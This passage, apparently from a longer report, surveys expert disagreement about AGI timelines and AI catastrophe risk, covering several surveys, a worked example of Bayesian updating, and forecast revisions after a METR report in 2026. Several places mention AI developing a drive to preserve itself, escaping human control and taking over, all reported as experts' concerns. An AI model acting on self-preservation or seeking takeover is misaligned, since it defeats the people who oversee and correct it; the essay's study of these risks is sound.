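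In the same survey, from April and May 2026, experts estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition required an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it did happen, a median year of 2050. Together, these estimates imply even odds by about 2057. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now give roughly even odds that a fairly similar milestone will come before 2028.

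The panel's dates are somewhat out of date because the experts gave them before METR's report on Anthropic and before the Riemann proof. During the survey, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, while the median expert had expected 3 hours 24 minutes by the end of the year.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has aged better, because it asked about risk separately for slow and rapid progress. It asked how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert said 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. News about capability can therefore matter a great deal to these experts, in contrast to the 2023 study. But even if they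 became certain of rapid progress, most would still think that such a catastrophe probably won't happen.

Some of the panel's older figures need careful reading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

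### What two older surveys asked

Critics of current methods often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In March 2025, AAAI (2025) reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the 475 respondents were from universities and 19% from companies.

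TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* took the survey question to be about adding computing power and data to current models. Some respondents may have read it that way too, but others may have included reinforcement learning, tools and harnesses in scaling. Someone who expected AGI to come from all of these together could have chosen either answer.

The survey is still useful as a record of what many researchers believed in early 2025. It doesn't cover their views since agents began doing much of AI companies' research work, and it had no questions about how long a new idea would take to find or whether the result would be dangerous.

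Field (2025) asked about danger in the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

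| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" | 27% |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% |
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that others overstate the risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The statement about existing methods was not among the five with the strongest correlations, which fits the idea that capability and danger are separate questions. But they are not completely separate, since the safety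 researchers in the sample were both more worried and more confident in existing methods.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. For example, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would find survival and resources useful for almost any goal. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their views. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

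The 2023 study counts against Field's explanation, since its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and barely changed their views. In Field's survey, reading a short passage about AI risk changed people's answers only slightly. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the work. Like the AAAI survey, his came before the results of 2026, and we don't know whether the people who trusted the off switch still do.

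### How good evidence can leave people further apart

People can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree for a long time. Suppose that Anna gives an 80% chance to the claim that current methods suffice for human-level AI, and Ben gives it 5%. Both then learn of a result that they consider twice as likely if the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, says

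new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Anna's odds rise from 4 to 1 (80%) to 8 to 1 (89%). Ben's rise from 1 to 19 (5%) to 2 to 19 (about 10%). Both have become more confident in the claim, but the gap between them has grown from 75 percentage points to 79.

| Independent results of this strength | Anna | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 75 |
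| 1 | 89% | 10% | 79 |
| 3 | 97% | 30% | 67 |
| 5 | 99% | 63% | 36 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 93% | 7 |

They would converge eventually, but Ben needs five such results, all independent, before he thinks the claim is more likely true than false. A run of new scores on similar benchmarks may count as only one or two rows of the table.

All this assumes that Anna and Ben agree about what the evidence means. If Ben thinks the result is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, he stays at 5% no matter how many similar results he sees.

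When METR put Mythos on its chart in May 2026, many people took the result as evidence that superintelligence was near. Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* replied that the chart covers only software and requires only 50% success. Marcus also thought that much of the recent improvement had probably come from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, and that the chart therefore supported his own view. If Ben agreed with Marcus and considered the result twice as likely if the claim were false, his probability would fall from 5% to 2.6% on the same day that Anna's rose to 89%.

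Marcus had recommended such hybrids years earlier, so he didn't invent the explanation to save his theory. But neither Anna nor Ben can learn anything from results if they can explain every result equally well after the fact.

Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot disagree about a probability if they started with the same beliefs and each one's current probability is common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. Anna and Ben plainly don't meet it. They could still treat each other's opinions as evidence, and people do this to some extent. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

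### Where the starting points come from

Forecasters often start by asking how frequently similar things have happened, but people disagree about what AI is similar to. The sceptics in the 2023 study started by observing that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group compared AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species and noted that when humans reached new continents, many large mammals died out.

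Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity can depend on what AI is compared with. Under one textbook rule, if something has never happened in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). If we compare AI with 50 earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, the rule gives about 2%. If we count 1,000 technologies, it gives 0.1%, close to the sceptics' estimate. But nobody can say how many technologies there have been, and if the right comparison is the arrival of humans, none of them are relevant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no historical record of such catastrophes and no standard method for estimating their probability.

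People also disagree about which side has the burden of proof. One commenter on the 2023 study argued that sceptics can simply point out that nothing like this has ever happened, so the concerned side must argue at length that the future will be different. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

The difficulty is that both sides think the other's conclusion depends on the longer chain. Suppose five independent things each have an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all of them happen is

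0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If a catastrophe requires all five conditions, its probability is 33%. If avoiding a catastrophe requires all five, as the concerned group believes, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. The same arithmetic supports either side, so doubting arguments because they are long doesn't help settle the dispute until people agree on which outcome happens by default.

The INSEAD working paper *Why They Disagree* sorts disagreements in debates on Lex Fridman's podcast into those about definitions, facts, causes and moral judgements. Benchmarks mostly supply facts, but the question of whether humanity would survive by default is mainly about causes, so people will probably keep disagreeing about it however high AI systems score.

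### Private evidence, money and reputation

In 2023 both groups worked from the same material, but in 2026 some people have seen much more than others, partly because Anthropic redacted METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. An outsider who has changed their view less than METR's staff have may therefore be reasoning just as well from less information.

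The secrecy also makes people's motives matter more, because readers have to decide whom to trust. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market launch ever when the report came out. Investors may like to hear that a company's AI is improving twice as fast as before. But they may not like to hear that it could escape human control, and Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

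METR also has a motive to please AI companies, since it depends on them for access. But Chan and Huamani mention some disagreement inside METR's team, which is mildly reassuring because a group that wanted to please a company or frighten the public could have left it out. The field is also small, and some of its members are close. Cotra and Paul Christiano, for example, are married, so their warnings are less independent than those of two strangers.

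Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company has raised over $1 billion for an alternative to LLMs, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on the claim that LLMs have serious limits. A commenter on the 2023 study thought the pressure was stronger on people who work on AI safety, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right. He argued that superforecasters would lose very little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

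These motives are real, but they probably explain less of the disagreement than each side thinks. The superforecasters had little to gain from their low estimate, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about AI for years, did much of the work that made it possible. Motives are also a poor guide to who is right, because almost everyone who knows the subject well works in it.

Reputation may matter more after a forecast fails. In *AI #194*, Zvi expects critics to declare the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes quietly, and argues that they should lose only some credibility. If Anna gave superintelligence in 2027 a 33% chance and Ben gave it 1%, then by Bayes' rule a year without it would favour Ben by about 1.5 to 1 (99% to 67%), whereas its arrival would favour Anna by 33 to 1. People who fear being mocked for a false alarm may therefore be more cautious in public than their beliefs justify.

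### Who changed their minds in November 2026

Several well-informed people did change their forecasts after METR's report of 5 November. Rodriguez reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up, said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely.

She also reports that Buck Shlegeris now sees about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year, and thinks AI would then probably take over. Together, these estimates imply at least a one-in-six chance that AI developed in the next year takes over. In 2023, the sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at a little over one in a thousand.

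The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article on AI speeding up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo also moved their dates earlier.

These changes show that the people concerned respond to evidence, but most of the changes followed from one report about one company, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

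These changes of mind do not amount to convergence either. Greenblatt and Shlegeris already worked on the risks of advanced AI, and they changed their minds mainly about speed. Mother Jones reports that some people who used to be more sceptical have also partly changed their views, but LeCun and Marcus have not. This roughly matches the example of Anna and Ben. People who already thought that AI could speed up its own development saw the report as strong evidence that it was happening, while someone who expects LLMs to improve only on checkable tasks could note that METR had measured mostly checkable tasks.

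Zvi, who thinks the forecasters should have moved months earlier, also considers part of the reaction excessive. Forecasters show some sign of reacting to news in waves. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked public forecasts and found that nearly everyone who revised theirs in 2025 moved to a later date, while everyone who revised theirs between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. A perfect forecaster's next change should be impossible to predict from the last one. When so many people move the same way for months, they are either receiving a run of real surprises or reacting too slowly to each one.
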